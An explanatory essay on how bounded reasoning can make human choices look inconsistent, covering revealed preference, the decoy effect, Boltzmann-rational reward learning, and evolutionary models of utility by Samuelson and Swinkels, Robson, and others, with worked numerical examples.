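# Why bounded human reasoning may produce seemingly irrational preferences, and what that implies for learning human values from behaviour

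## What does it take to read someone's values from their choices?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all try to work out what people want by watching what they do. An economist may need to predict how drivers will respond to a new tax. A computer scientist may want a machine to act for someone who has never written their wishes down. This is difficult because people's choices often look inconsistent. What someone wants can change with the options they are shown, and the price they will pay can depend on a number that has nothing to do with the goods. One family of explanations holds that such patterns are to be expected from a mind with limited information and limited power to reason. If that is right, it affects how far choices can serve as evidence of a person's values, meaning what the person actually cares about.

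The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, describe someone who eats cashews from a bowl on the coffee table but leaves the cashews in the pantry alone. The person may like cashews enough to reach for the bowl but not enough to walk to the pantry, or may have forgotten that the pantry has any. Or the person may prefer not to eat cashews but give in when they are within reach, in which case the untouched pantry is the better guide to what the person values. Samuelson and Swinkels are interested in a fourth possibility, choice-set dependence, where the desire itself changes with the options present. A host who wanted to please this guest would refill the bowl under some of these explanations and hide it under others.

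### Revealed preference

The standard economic method for inferring preferences from choices goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938 (not the Larry Samuelson of the cashew example). *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals, without being asked, that she prefers the basket she bought. A preference in this sense is a ranking of options that her choices express, or that an observer takes them to express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, the approach grew out of an attempt to remove mental states from economics altogether. Economists now use it more modestly, to construct a ranking from observed choices and to check whether the choices fit any ranking at all.

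Samuelson's "weak axiom" requires consistency. A shopper who has revealed a preference for one basket over another must not reveal the opposite preference on a different occasion. Suppose that in one week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she spends £10 on two apples and four pears. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £10 on four apples and two pears. In the first week she could have bought the four apples and two pears for £8, so she revealed a preference for the basket she chose. In the second week she could have bought the two apples and four pears for £8, so she revealed the opposite preference, which violates the weak axiom.

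A ranking must also be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must prefer tea to cocoa. Without transitivity there is no utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the person always chooses the option with the highest expected number. If someone preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, the number for tea would have to be larger than itself. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's axiom to exclude cycles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the case that researchers actually face, a finite list of purchases and prices. He proved that a slightly relaxed version of the no-cycles condition holds exactly when there is some utility function under which every purchase on the list was at least as good as anything else the person could afford.

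A failure is harder to interpret. Schenone (2023) notes that when choices break the weak axiom, either the relation economists build from those choices is not a complete and transitive ranking, or it is one but does not account for the choices, and the failure alone does not show which. Sometimes the observer has treated several people as one chooser. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that households frequently fail consistency tests, and economists responded by modelling a household as several people who bargain, each with their own preferences. The conditions also apply only to a person's preferences at a single moment, so someone who wanted tea last year and wants coffee now has changed their mind, which does not violate the conditions.

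The cashew eater has not clearly broken any of these rules. Getting a cashew from the pantry takes a walk, so it is not quite the same option as a cashew in the bowl. Violations are clearer when the two options stay exactly the same and only the other options on offer change.

### The decoy effect

If a person ranks B above A, adding a third option, C, should not make them rank A above B, though they might choose C if it is better than both. Economists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

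Suppose someone is choosing between two apartments, each scored out of ten for size and location. Apartment A gets 8 for size and 5 for location, and apartment B gets 5 for size and 8 for location. The person picks B. Then apartment C becomes available, with 7 for size and 4 for location. C is worse than A on both counts, so nobody who can have A should want it, but it beats B on size. With C on the list, the person picks A. No single ranking fits both choices, because the person chose B over A the first time and A over B the second. Psychologists call C a decoy and A its target, and they call the shift towards the target the decoy effect, or attraction effect.

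Researchers have disagreed somewhat about how often people do this. Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when they replaced numbers with more natural materials, such as pictures of apples and oranges with a mouldy apple as the decoy. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (2025), Hasan, Liu and colleagues asked 2,293 people in the United States to choose among apartments, laptops, paper towels and other goods. They committed to their main analyses in advance. For the people who saw three options, they varied whether the scores appeared as numbers or bar graphs, the layout of the display, and the order of the options. The effect was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 resulting conditions, and in many of them people chose the target about one and a half times as often as its competitor. The effect was weaker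 with graphs, and weaker when the competitor sat between the target and the decoy.

The effect is much smaller outside the laboratory. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They took pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, and measured how preference changed when one of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale. Preference shifted towards that wine by roughly 1%, and by much less among people who bought wine often. They had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same store on the same day, so the estimate is rough. Still, it seems that the effect is real, that its size depends heavily on the setting, and that familiarity with the goods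 weakens it.

Some reversals of this kind are sensible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. This is formally the same violation, because a third option that the visitor did not take reversed the order of the other two. But the offer of cocaine presumably changed what the visitor expected staying for tea to involve. An observer who recorded only the options and the choices could not tell the sensible visitor from the apartment hunter.

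### Bounded rationality

Paul Samuelson's method deliberately leaves out how people think. Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, thought this was its flaw. In 1957 he coined the term "bounded rationality" for decision making under limits of information, time, memory or computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes his earlier description of the task as replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms could manage, given what they know and can compute.

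The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated why the unbounded standard is awkward even as an ideal. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so a perfectly rational agent would work it out before betting. For a human, guessing is better whenever the calculation would take more effort than the prize is worth, yet the unbounded standard counts guessing as a failure of reason.

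People with limited time therefore rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that are accurate enough in many cases. The apartment hunter may have used one. Comparing A with B is hard because it means weighing size against location, but A is clearly better than C without any weighing. Hasan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the effect is stronger when the target and decoy are side by side. In most situations, an option that is clearly better than another is probably not a bad choice.

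Shortcuts can produce random or systematic errors. If a renter values A and B equally but their attention wanders, chance decides between them. A will win about fifty times in a hundred, and an observer who counts the choices will get a fair picture of the renter's values because the random errors average out. If adding the decoy C to every list makes A win sixty times in a hundred, the error is systematic. Observing ten thousand choices instead of a hundred will give a more precise figure, but it will still be sixty per cent, because the decoy shifts choices predictably towards A. Psychologists call a systematic departure from a stated standard of judgement or choice a cognitive bias. The decoy effect is one example. Another is anchoring, in which a number that someone has just considered pulls their estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant.

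### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Computer scientists came to the same problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical scores, and gradually improves its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation. The scores come from a reward function, which expresses the program's goal in numbers. A reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows a harder example, cleaning a table, from earlier work on robots. Someone would have to decide how many points the robot should lose for knocking over a glass, or for throwing away a letter that someone left there.

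Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. One common version starts with a guess, computes how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the result with what the person did, and adjusts the guess until the two roughly agree. A reward function can still score options in situations the person never met, where simply copying the person would be of little use. Google has applied the method to route planning, using 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. In a parallel tradition that Rust helped pioneer, economists use much the same mathematics to recover preferences from sequences of choices.

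Besides watching what people do, a learner can show them two things and ask which they prefer. Developers of large language models rely on this because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

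All of these methods must allow for the fact that people do not always pick the option they like better. The usual allowance is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often and that their errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. The name comes from a formula in statistical physics. For two options A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the rule is

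P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A, and β sets how closely choices follow rewards. Say β is 1 and A is worth 2 more than B. Then exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1 divided by 1.135 gives 0.88, so the person picks A 88% of the time. If the two are worth the same, the probability is 50%. With β at 0 it is 50% whatever the rewards are, and with β at 3 the same difference of 2 gives better than 99%. Liu and colleagues use the version with β equal to 1, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

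The randomness in the rule can represent the person's mistakes or, in the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the observer's ignorance. In that tradition, the person always makes the best choice but appears to choose partly at random because the choice depends on things the observer cannot see. The formula is the same under both interpretations. With three or more options, the odds of choosing A over B still depend only on r(A) and r(B). If β is 1 and r(A) exceeds r(B) by 2, those odds are about 7.4 to 1, whether or not C is available. The rule can therefore account for random error, but not for a decoy that changes those odds.

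A choice depends on what a person wants, what they believe, and how they reason from these to an act. Someone who chooses apartment A over B and C may care most about space. Or they may care most about location, but wrongly believe that B's street is noisy at night. Or they may care about both equally, and have chosen A because it was so obviously better than C. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

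## Why would evolution make us want anything besides offspring?

People like food, sex and warmth for their own sake, and often take steps to have sex without having children. This is surprising because natural selection favours fitness, which means expected reproductive success, so one might expect people to care about having descendants and treat everything else as a means to that end. Someone like that would eat to stay alive long enough to have children, and would not care about the taste.

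Samuelson and Swinkels explain these extra wants as corrections for people's misjudgements about what their actions will lead to. A liking for the right actions can make up for some of these errors. If that is correct, the strength of a want depends partly on how badly our ancestors judged the consequences of acting on it, so an observer could not treat that strength simply as a measure of how much the act was worth to those ancestors.

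### A model with one decision

The agent in the model makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option. Samuelson and Swinkels mostly think of the option as a chance to eat, and of success as surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary by situation. A jealous rival standing over the food lowers p, and a drought lowers q because it makes skipping a meal more dangerous. If p and q never changed, there would be little to explain, because selection could simply make the better act attractive.

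The agent never sees the probabilities p and q, only a noisy signal about each, s(p) and s(q). A higher signal means that the probability is likely to be higher. The agent converts each signal into an estimate of the probability using a rule φ, which always gives a higher estimate for a higher signal. But the agent must use the same φ for every signal, whatever the signal is about and however reliable it is.

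Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. Accepting the option also gives it a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards. If the option is a meal, y is the pleasure of eating. It can be negative, and if it is zero the agent cares about success alone. The agent's estimate of how much accepting would improve its chances is

δ = φ(s(p)) − φ(s(q))

and it accepts whenever y + δ is greater than zero. With y at 0.2, for instance, it accepts unless it believes that doing so would lower its chance of success by 20 percentage points or more.

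Random mutations produce agents with different values of y, and those whose y leads to more successes leave more descendants. An agent's success doesn't depend on how the others behave, so the population should end up with whatever y gives the highest chance of success.

### Why selection does not simply improve the beliefs

Selection can compensate for faulty beliefs by adjusting desires more easily than it can fix the beliefs themselves. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of carrots. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. To get the same result through beliefs, selection would have to produce a brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A, what it does in the body, and how that affects reproduction. That would also have to happen by trial and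 error, with vastly more to get right. People can't pick up the missing knowledge from experience either, because nobody lives long enough to learn by trial which nutrients lead to healthy births, or that many generations of plenty can end in a famine next year. Extra brainpower also has drawbacks, since a large brain needs a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous.

Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume people interpret every signal by a single rule. People interpret a growl differently from a weather forecast, for example. But the argument only requires that people have fewer ways of interpreting evidence than there are kinds of situation, which is hard to dispute.

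In the model, there is also a mathematical reason why a better φ is not enough. An agent with y at zero accepts when φ(s(p)) is greater than φ(s(q)). Because φ always turns a higher signal into a higher estimate, this happens exactly when s(p) is greater than s(q). Any other φ with this property leads to the same choices, even if its estimates are much more accurate.

### The best value of y

Let Δ be the true difference in the chances of success, p − q. An agent that knew Δ would do best to accept whenever Δ was above zero, but the actual agent knows only its estimate, δ. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the average Δ across all situations that produce a given δ never falls as δ rises.

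An agent with a given y is exactly undecided when δ equals −y. If the true difference averages more than zero in those situations, accepting is the better choice in them, and a mutant with a slightly higher y, who does accept, will succeed more often. If it averages less than zero, a mutant with a slightly lower y will do better. No small change helps when the average is exactly zero. Samuelson and Swinkels call this result Proposition 1. The best y satisfies

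E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

where the left-hand side means the average true difference in the situations where the agent's estimate is −y. Selection can get there in small steps, by making each generation like steak a little more or a little less.

So zero is the best y only if the two acts are equally good, on average, in the situations where the agent believes they are equally good. An agent that reads its signals perfectly meets this condition. It still makes mistakes because the signals are noisy, but liking either act would not reduce them, so it needs to want only success. An agent that reads its signals badly generally needs other wants too, and according to Samuelson and Swinkels, the number of things people enjoy suggests that we are this kind of agent. People also don't need to enjoy an act if they already like what it leads to and know that it leads there. In their example, someone who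 likes sex and understands how courtship is connected to it will take up courtship without enjoying it.

### Errors at the margin

Proposition 1 requires the best y to make the average true benefit zero when δ is −y. This y need not correct the agent's average error, so selection does not always add to the appeal of what people tend to underrate or subtract from the appeal of what they overrate. In the first of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the true benefit to a forager of stopping to eat averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. Setting δ to −y gives 0.1 − 0.5y = 0, so the best y is 0.2.

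| Forager's estimate (δ) | True average difference | Choice with y = 0 | Choice with y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.10 | Walk on | Walk on |
| −0.1 | +0.05 | Walk on (a mistake) | Eat |
| +0.6 | +0.40 | Eat | Eat |

Suppose that δ is 0.6 in a typical situation, where the true difference is only 0.4. The forager usually overrates eating, but this does no harm because eating is the right choice in those situations anyway, so having less appetite would not help. When δ is slightly below zero, however, the forager underrates eating, and without some pleasure in food it would skip meals that it should eat. Selection acts only on errors in near-ties, because only those errors can change what the forager does.

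The best y also depends on how informative the forager's beliefs are. If the true difference averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, making δ much less informative, the best y would be 1. Since δ cannot be lower than −1, the forager would then eat practically every time, whatever it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is like this. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but then the urge to blink becomes too strong to resist, presumably because our ancestors hardly ever had good evidence that they should stop blinking. They make a similar point about trying not to cough at a dinner party after some water goes down the wrong way. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, since nobody has measured how good our ancestors' evidence about blinking was.

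In the second example, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The value of q is always 1/3, but the signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to q. The agent takes both signals at face value. When it thinks the two acts are equally good, p could be anything from 0 to 1, so p averages 1/2. That is better than 1/3, so the agent is too reluctant to accept. When the signal about q exceeds p by 1/3, p can only be between 0 and 2/3, so it averages 1/3 and the two acts really are equally good. The best y is therefore 1/3.

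This agent succeeds 50% of the time with y at zero and about 52.5% of the time with y at 1/3. An agent that knew q was 1/3 would succeed about 55.6% of the time. The extra want makes up for less than half of the success lost to the bad signal, because it pushes the agent towards accepting in every situation, including those where p is very low. So even with the best y, the agent still makes mistakes, and an observer who knew the true probabilities would see it err in a predictable direction.

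The right correction also differs between situations. If q were always 1/2 in this example, the best y would be zero, and if q were always 3/4, it would be −1/2. Changing the shape of φ can make zero the best y for one value of q but not for the others. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that an agent never needs y if a given signal means the same thing whichever act it is about. Otherwise, except by coincidence, some nonzero y will do better than zero.

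In the second example, the agent wrongly takes q to be 1/2 on average. In the third, it is right about both acts on average but still needs a correction. Here q is always 1/4, and the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1/2, which averages 1/4. The agent again knows p exactly. Usually p is small, but occasionally it is large, and it also averages 1/4. Because the signal never exceeds 1/2, the agent can only think the acts are equally good when p is below 1/2. This excludes the rare large values that raise the average of p, which is only about 0.18 in the remaining situations. The agent is therefore too keen on the option when the choice is close, so the best y is slightly negative, at about −0.06.

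### Too few children to learn from

The economist Arthur Robson reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). He considered a person who repeatedly chooses between two options that give varying amounts of something such as food, without knowing the odds of each amount. Each amount of food leads to a certain rate of producing offspring. Robson proved that someone whose utility for food matches that rate can follow a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities, and end up with the better option whatever the odds. He also proved the converse, that anyone who manages this for all possible odds must be choosing as if they had that utility function.

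Such a person could in principle ignore the food and count the children that each option produced. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains that people have too few children for this to work. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. Someone who tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie will commit to the wrong one a third of the time. An individual born with a liking for A never makes this mistake and has 5/3 offspring on average, against 14/9 for the experimenter. At those rates, its line would be about twice as large as the experimenter's after ten generations. The inborn liking reflects the experience of many ancestors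 rather than that of one individual.

Robson compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Only winning counts in chess, but no program can look far enough ahead to see which moves win. Deep Blue instead looks a few moves ahead and scores the position by the pieces that are left. A good set of scores reflects how much each piece contributed to winning in many earlier games. In Robson's account, food and sex are like the pieces, and we value them because they contributed to having offspring in the past.

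Robson's explanation and Samuelson and Swinkels's are compatible, but they imply different things about how strong a want should be. In Robson's model, the utility of food matches what it contributes to having offspring, so someone who knew how much a person wanted each food could work out how much it helped their ancestors have offspring. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, utility makes up for a misjudgement, so a valuable act needs no utility of its own if people judge it correctly.

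A third model divides the relevant knowledge between ancestors and the individual. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) use a metaphor for the long-run result of selection, in which nature is an employer who designs an employee's motives. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food, hold long enough for selection to respond to them. Others, such as where the prey is today, are local, and only the individual can learn them. If the individual knew both kinds, a desire for offspring alone would produce the best choices. If utility could depend on every local detail, selection could produce an automaton that got satisfaction only from the right act in each circumstance. Rayo and Robson think humans are closer to a third case, in which the individual lacks the ancestral knowledge and utility does not adjust to each local detail.

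For that case they prove that offspring plus a separate term for the act is enough. If a hunter's local knowledge suggests hunting for two hours, but someone who also had the ancestral knowledge would hunt for three, a liking for hunting can make up the difference. The same liking can work on days when the best amount is four hours or one. In their model, each amount is best for only one state of local knowledge, so the pull towards a little more hunting can be exactly right at every amount. The proof requires, among other things, that activities do not make each other less worthwhile.

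Rayo and Robson's individual reasons perfectly from incomplete information and makes the best possible choice in the environment that shaped its wants. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent misreads its information and has only one y to correct for this, so it keeps making mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels's model therefore explains more of the choices that look irrational, though it has to assume more about how poorly people reason.

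Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer, as evidence that people want things besides offspring. People who wanted only descendants would presumably have spent the extra income on having more of them. This evidence doesn't help us choose between the three models, because in all of them people have other wants, which they might satisfy at the expense of having children.

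### Artificial agents with the wrong goal

Computer scientists can test this idea directly by giving the same program different reward functions and counting how often it succeeds. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define an agent's optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it across a range of environments, where fitness is a score the researchers choose. Fitness itself is one of the candidate reward functions, so the optimal one does at least as well on average. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels for a related view of human utility.

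In one experiment, the agent was a simulated bird that hunted for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm at the end of a corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see the worm only when they were in the same square. It planned ahead carefully but ignored where it had already looked, so it kept expecting food in places where it had once found some. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

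A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. Singh and colleagues then searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in that place. The best mix weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989, and with it the bird ate about 409 worms. The novelty reward kept the bird moving systematically from corridor to corridor, even though its beliefs about the food's location were no more accurate than before.

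In another experiment the agent had to find boxes, open them, and eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one made it slightly less unpleasant than usual for a hungry agent to have a box half open. Agents with this reward function opened empty boxes for thousands of steps. When the food appeared, they already knew how to get it, and over their whole lives they ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating.

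According to Proposition 1, a perfect reader of signals needs no extra wants, so a different reward should give no advantage to an agent with no relevant limits. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a bird that could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When it could plan eight steps ahead, which was always enough to reach the worm, no reward function did better than a reward for eating. When it could not plan at all, it moved at random whatever the reward. Between these extremes the novelty reward helped, and at some planning depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

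Sorg and colleagues also compared the bird that could not see the worm from a distance with one that kept track of where it had looked. Over 200,000 steps, the forgetful bird ate fewer than two worms on average when rewarded only for eating, and about 14,900 with the best mixture of rewards. The bird that kept track ate about 23,000. As in Samuelson and Swinkels's second example, the extra want partly made up for the limitation.

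These experiments show that a limited agent can do far better at a goal by wanting something else. They do not show that natural selection would have found novelty, because the researchers chose it as an ingredient, expecting it to help. The experiments also illustrate a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who watched the successful bird and worked out its reward function correctly would conclude that it cared mainly about novelty, even though the designers' goal was for it to eat worms.

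### Does this make wants unrelated to fitness?

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept the basic theory, which they call Gap Theory because utility fills the gap between an act's real effect on fitness and the agent's estimate of it. But they argue that Samuelson and Swinkels, and Rayo and Robson after them, wrongly conclude from it that an act's utility is unrelated to its fitness. If so, sex would be fun only by accident. Korb and Brumley reply that the errors utility corrects need not be random. For example, people might underestimate both the benefits of acts that help fitness and the harms of acts that reduce it, and so evolve to enjoy the former and dislike the latter.

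They are right that the theory does not require random errors, but they overlook the point about margins in their example. An agent that believed every difference was half its true size would still choose the better act every time, so extra wants would give it no selective advantage.

Samuelson and Swinkels probably never drew this conclusion. Immediately after their first example, they say that an act with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, so powerful urges to eat certain foods and flee dangerous animals are unsurprising. Korb and Brumley quote no passage in which Samuelson and Swinkels say otherwise. Their evidence is an abstract by Rayo and Robson, revised in 2014. In it, Rayo and Robson call the common view that people want things in proportion to what they contribute to fitness "inaccurate", and say that the individual's ignorance of an outcome's significance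 determines how much they want it. In an earlier abstract, Rayo and Robson called the common view only "incomplete" and said that the best preference depends on both the outcome's significance and the individual's ignorance of it. Korb and Brumley's criticism fits the later abstract, but not the earlier one or Samuelson and Swinkels's paper.

Korb and Brumley also ran a simulation in which each agent chose between an act A and its alternative, using its beliefs about the two and its inborn utility for A. Successful agents produced offspring with slightly different utilities. They then measured the correlation between an agent's utility for A and its number of offspring, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Over 30 runs of each of three set-ups, the average correlations were about −0.013, 0 and 0.012. They conclude that the relationship can be negative, absent or positive,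 depending on the circumstances.

The first and last of these figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are tiny. A correlation of 0.013 means that differences in utility account for less than 0.02% of the variation in offspring. The set-ups also leave out most of the problem that Samuelson and Swinkels were trying to solve, because the chances of success never changed during a run and the agents had no signals to misread. In the set-up with the negative correlation, A succeeded 15% of the time and the alternative 20%, and the agents initially believed the figures were 16% and 20%. In the set-up with the positive correlation, the true figures were 20% and 15%, and the initial beliefs were 19% and 14%. In both, an agent with no utility for A would have chosen the better act. The first correlation was probably negative because A was the worse act, and agents who liked it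 a lot chose it and had fewer offspring. The other was probably positive because A was the better act.

Korb and Brumley compared agents who differed in how much they liked the same act, but the claim they were attacking is about whether people like more valuable acts more than less valuable ones. Their simulation has only one act with a utility of its own, so it cannot settle that question.

They also propose that feelings evolved before the ability to predict consequences. The first animals to have likes and dislikes would have had nothing else to guide them, so those that liked harmful acts would have died out. The ability to predict would then have evolved in animals whose likes already matched fitness. A second set of simulations started with agents that underrated A. The average utility for A reached 0.84 when utility began evolving 150 steps before prediction, but only 0.40 when the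 order was reversed. This fits their proposal, but the average utility also reached 0.74 when the agents' beliefs were accurate from the start and never changed, so that utility had no errors in belief to make up for. This is probably because liking A too much does no harm if A is always the better act.

The formula in Samuelson and Swinkels's first example shows the relationship they do describe most clearly. If the true benefit of an act averages a + bδ, its best utility is a/b. When δ averages zero, a is also the average benefit. Suppose one such act has an average benefit of 0.2 and people's beliefs about it are fairly informative (b = 0.5), so its best utility is 0.4. Another has an average benefit of only 0.1, but people's beliefs about it are poor (b = 0.2), so its best utility is 0.5. If people's information about both acts were equally good, the more valuable act would get the larger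 utility. Here, people would feel a stronger urge towards the second act, although it did their ancestors half as much good.

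## Why would a want depend on options that are not chosen?

A liking for steak has to guide more than one kind of decision. Samuelson and Swinkels compare someone deciding whether to go on a hunt that would yield a steak with someone deciding whether to eat a steak already in front of them. The food is the same, but our ancestors probably had better evidence about whether to hunt than about whether to eat. Herds and hunting methods change noticeably within a lifetime, so a hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is often right. The risk of famine stays much the same for many generations, and famines come with little warning, so someone who leaves a steak because food has been plentiful for years may be making a serious mistake.

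No single strength of liking for steak suits both the decision to hunt and the decision to eat. If people liked steak a lot, they would go on hunts they rightly thought were dangerous. If they liked it only a little, they would leave meals they should eat. In Samuelson and Swinkels's solution, people like steak moderately and also dislike leaving one uneaten. This dislike makes a steak on the table harder to refuse, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to hunt, because a person who stays at home isn't leaving a steak uneaten.

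### A utility for refusing

Samuelson and Swinkels model this with an agent in two situations, the hunt and the steak at hand. Eating adds the same amount, y, to the agent's utility in both. When the steak is at hand, refusing it adds z, which can be negative. They call an option salient if its presence stimulates the senses reliably enough for evolution to attach a utility to forgoing it. A sizzling steak is salient, unlike one in the grocer's freezer. This is presumably why cookie shops let the smell of baking drift through the mall.

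The agent goes hunting when y + δ₁ is above zero, and eats the steak at hand when y − z + δ₂ is above zero. As before, δ stands for the agent's estimate of the benefit of accepting and Δ for the true difference, now with a number for each situation. By Proposition 1, the best push towards an act is the one that leaves the agent undecided exactly where the two choices really are equally good on average. Proposition 2 applies this to both situations at once. It states that z = 0 is best if and only if some number t* satisfies

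E(Δ₁ | δ₁ = t*) = E(Δ₂ | δ₂ = t*) = 0

In words, y is enough on its own only if the same estimate marks the true break-even point for both the hunt and the steak at hand. Setting y to −t* then gives the right push in both cases. Otherwise, y can provide the right push for the hunt, and z can make up the difference when the steak is available.

The condition holds if the signals about hunting and eating vary in the same way and a given signal means the same thing in both situations. That would be a coincidence for most pairs of situations, so Samuelson and Swinkels expect choice-set dependence to be the norm among people who process information imperfectly. (The published sentence on this point has "nonoptimal" where the argument needs "optimal".)

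### The steak in numbers

In Samuelson and Swinkels's Example 4, refusing has a fixed 1/2 chance of success, but the agent's signal about that chance is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows exactly how likely eating is to succeed. That probability is equally likely to be anything from 3/8 to 3/4 for the steak at hand, and anything from 1/8 to 1 for the hunt. Both average 9/16, slightly better than refusing.

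The best push towards the steak at hand is 3/8. With this push, the agent is undecided when its signal about refusing is 3/8 higher than the probability for eating. The signal can't exceed 1, so this happens only when the probability for eating is between 3/8 and 5/8. Within that range, the probability averages 1/2, the same as refusing. For the hunt, the same reasoning gives a push of 1/8, because the probability is then between 1/8 and 7/8. So y is 1/8. Since y − z must be 3/8, z is −1/4.

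The hunt gets the smaller push because the agent's knowledge is more valuable there. Some hunts are terrible ideas, the agent knows which, and a push of 3/8 would send it on too many of them. Eating the steak at hand is never much worse than refusing it, so overriding the agent's doubts about it does less harm.

Now suppose the agent's signal is 0.6 for eating and either 0.9 or 0.99 for refusing. Samuelson and Swinkels do not work through particular signals, so these values are added to illustrate their example.

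| Situation | Signal for refusing | Utility of eating | Utility of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.125 = 0.725 | 0.9 | Refuse |
| Steak at hand | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 | Eat |
| Steak at hand | 0.99 | 0.725 | 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74 | Refuse |

When the signal for refusing is 0.9, the agent turns down the hunt but eats the steak at hand. No fixed utility for steak fits both choices, because the utility would have to be below 0.3 to explain the refusal and above 0.3 to explain the eating. When the signal is 0.99, the agent resists the steak at hand but ends up with 0.74, instead of the 0.99 it would have had with no steak in sight. It would therefore give up as much as 0.25 to avoid seeing a steak it won't eat.

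Eating is always the right choice here, because it succeeds 60% of the time and refusing succeeds only 50% of the time. The high signals for refusing are noise. If hunts and steaks at hand were equally common, this agent would succeed 58.4% of the time. An agent with z at zero and the best single liking for steak, about 0.27, would succeed 58.1% of the time. The advantage is small, but small advantages can spread through a population over many generations.

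However, the model explains why a visible steak should be harder to refuse better than it explains why refusing should hurt. Success depends only on the difference between y and z when the steak is at hand, so an extra pleasure of 1/4 from eating a visible steak would lead to exactly the same meals as a penalty of 1/4 for refusing it. Samuelson and Swinkels exclude the extra pleasure by assuming that eating feels the same in both situations. But the two would feel different, and only the penalty would give people a reason to pay to avoid seeing a steak they were going to refuse. Selection might even favour the extra pleasure if our ancestors could often choose whether to be near food, since those who felt the penalty would sometimes have stayed away from meals they needed.

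### Does better information weaken the push?

In Example 4 the push is weaker where the agent's information is more useful, and Samuelson and Swinkels think this is the usual pattern. Information is more useful when there is more to know. The agent knows the exact probability for eating in both situations, but this helps more with the hunt because hunts vary more.

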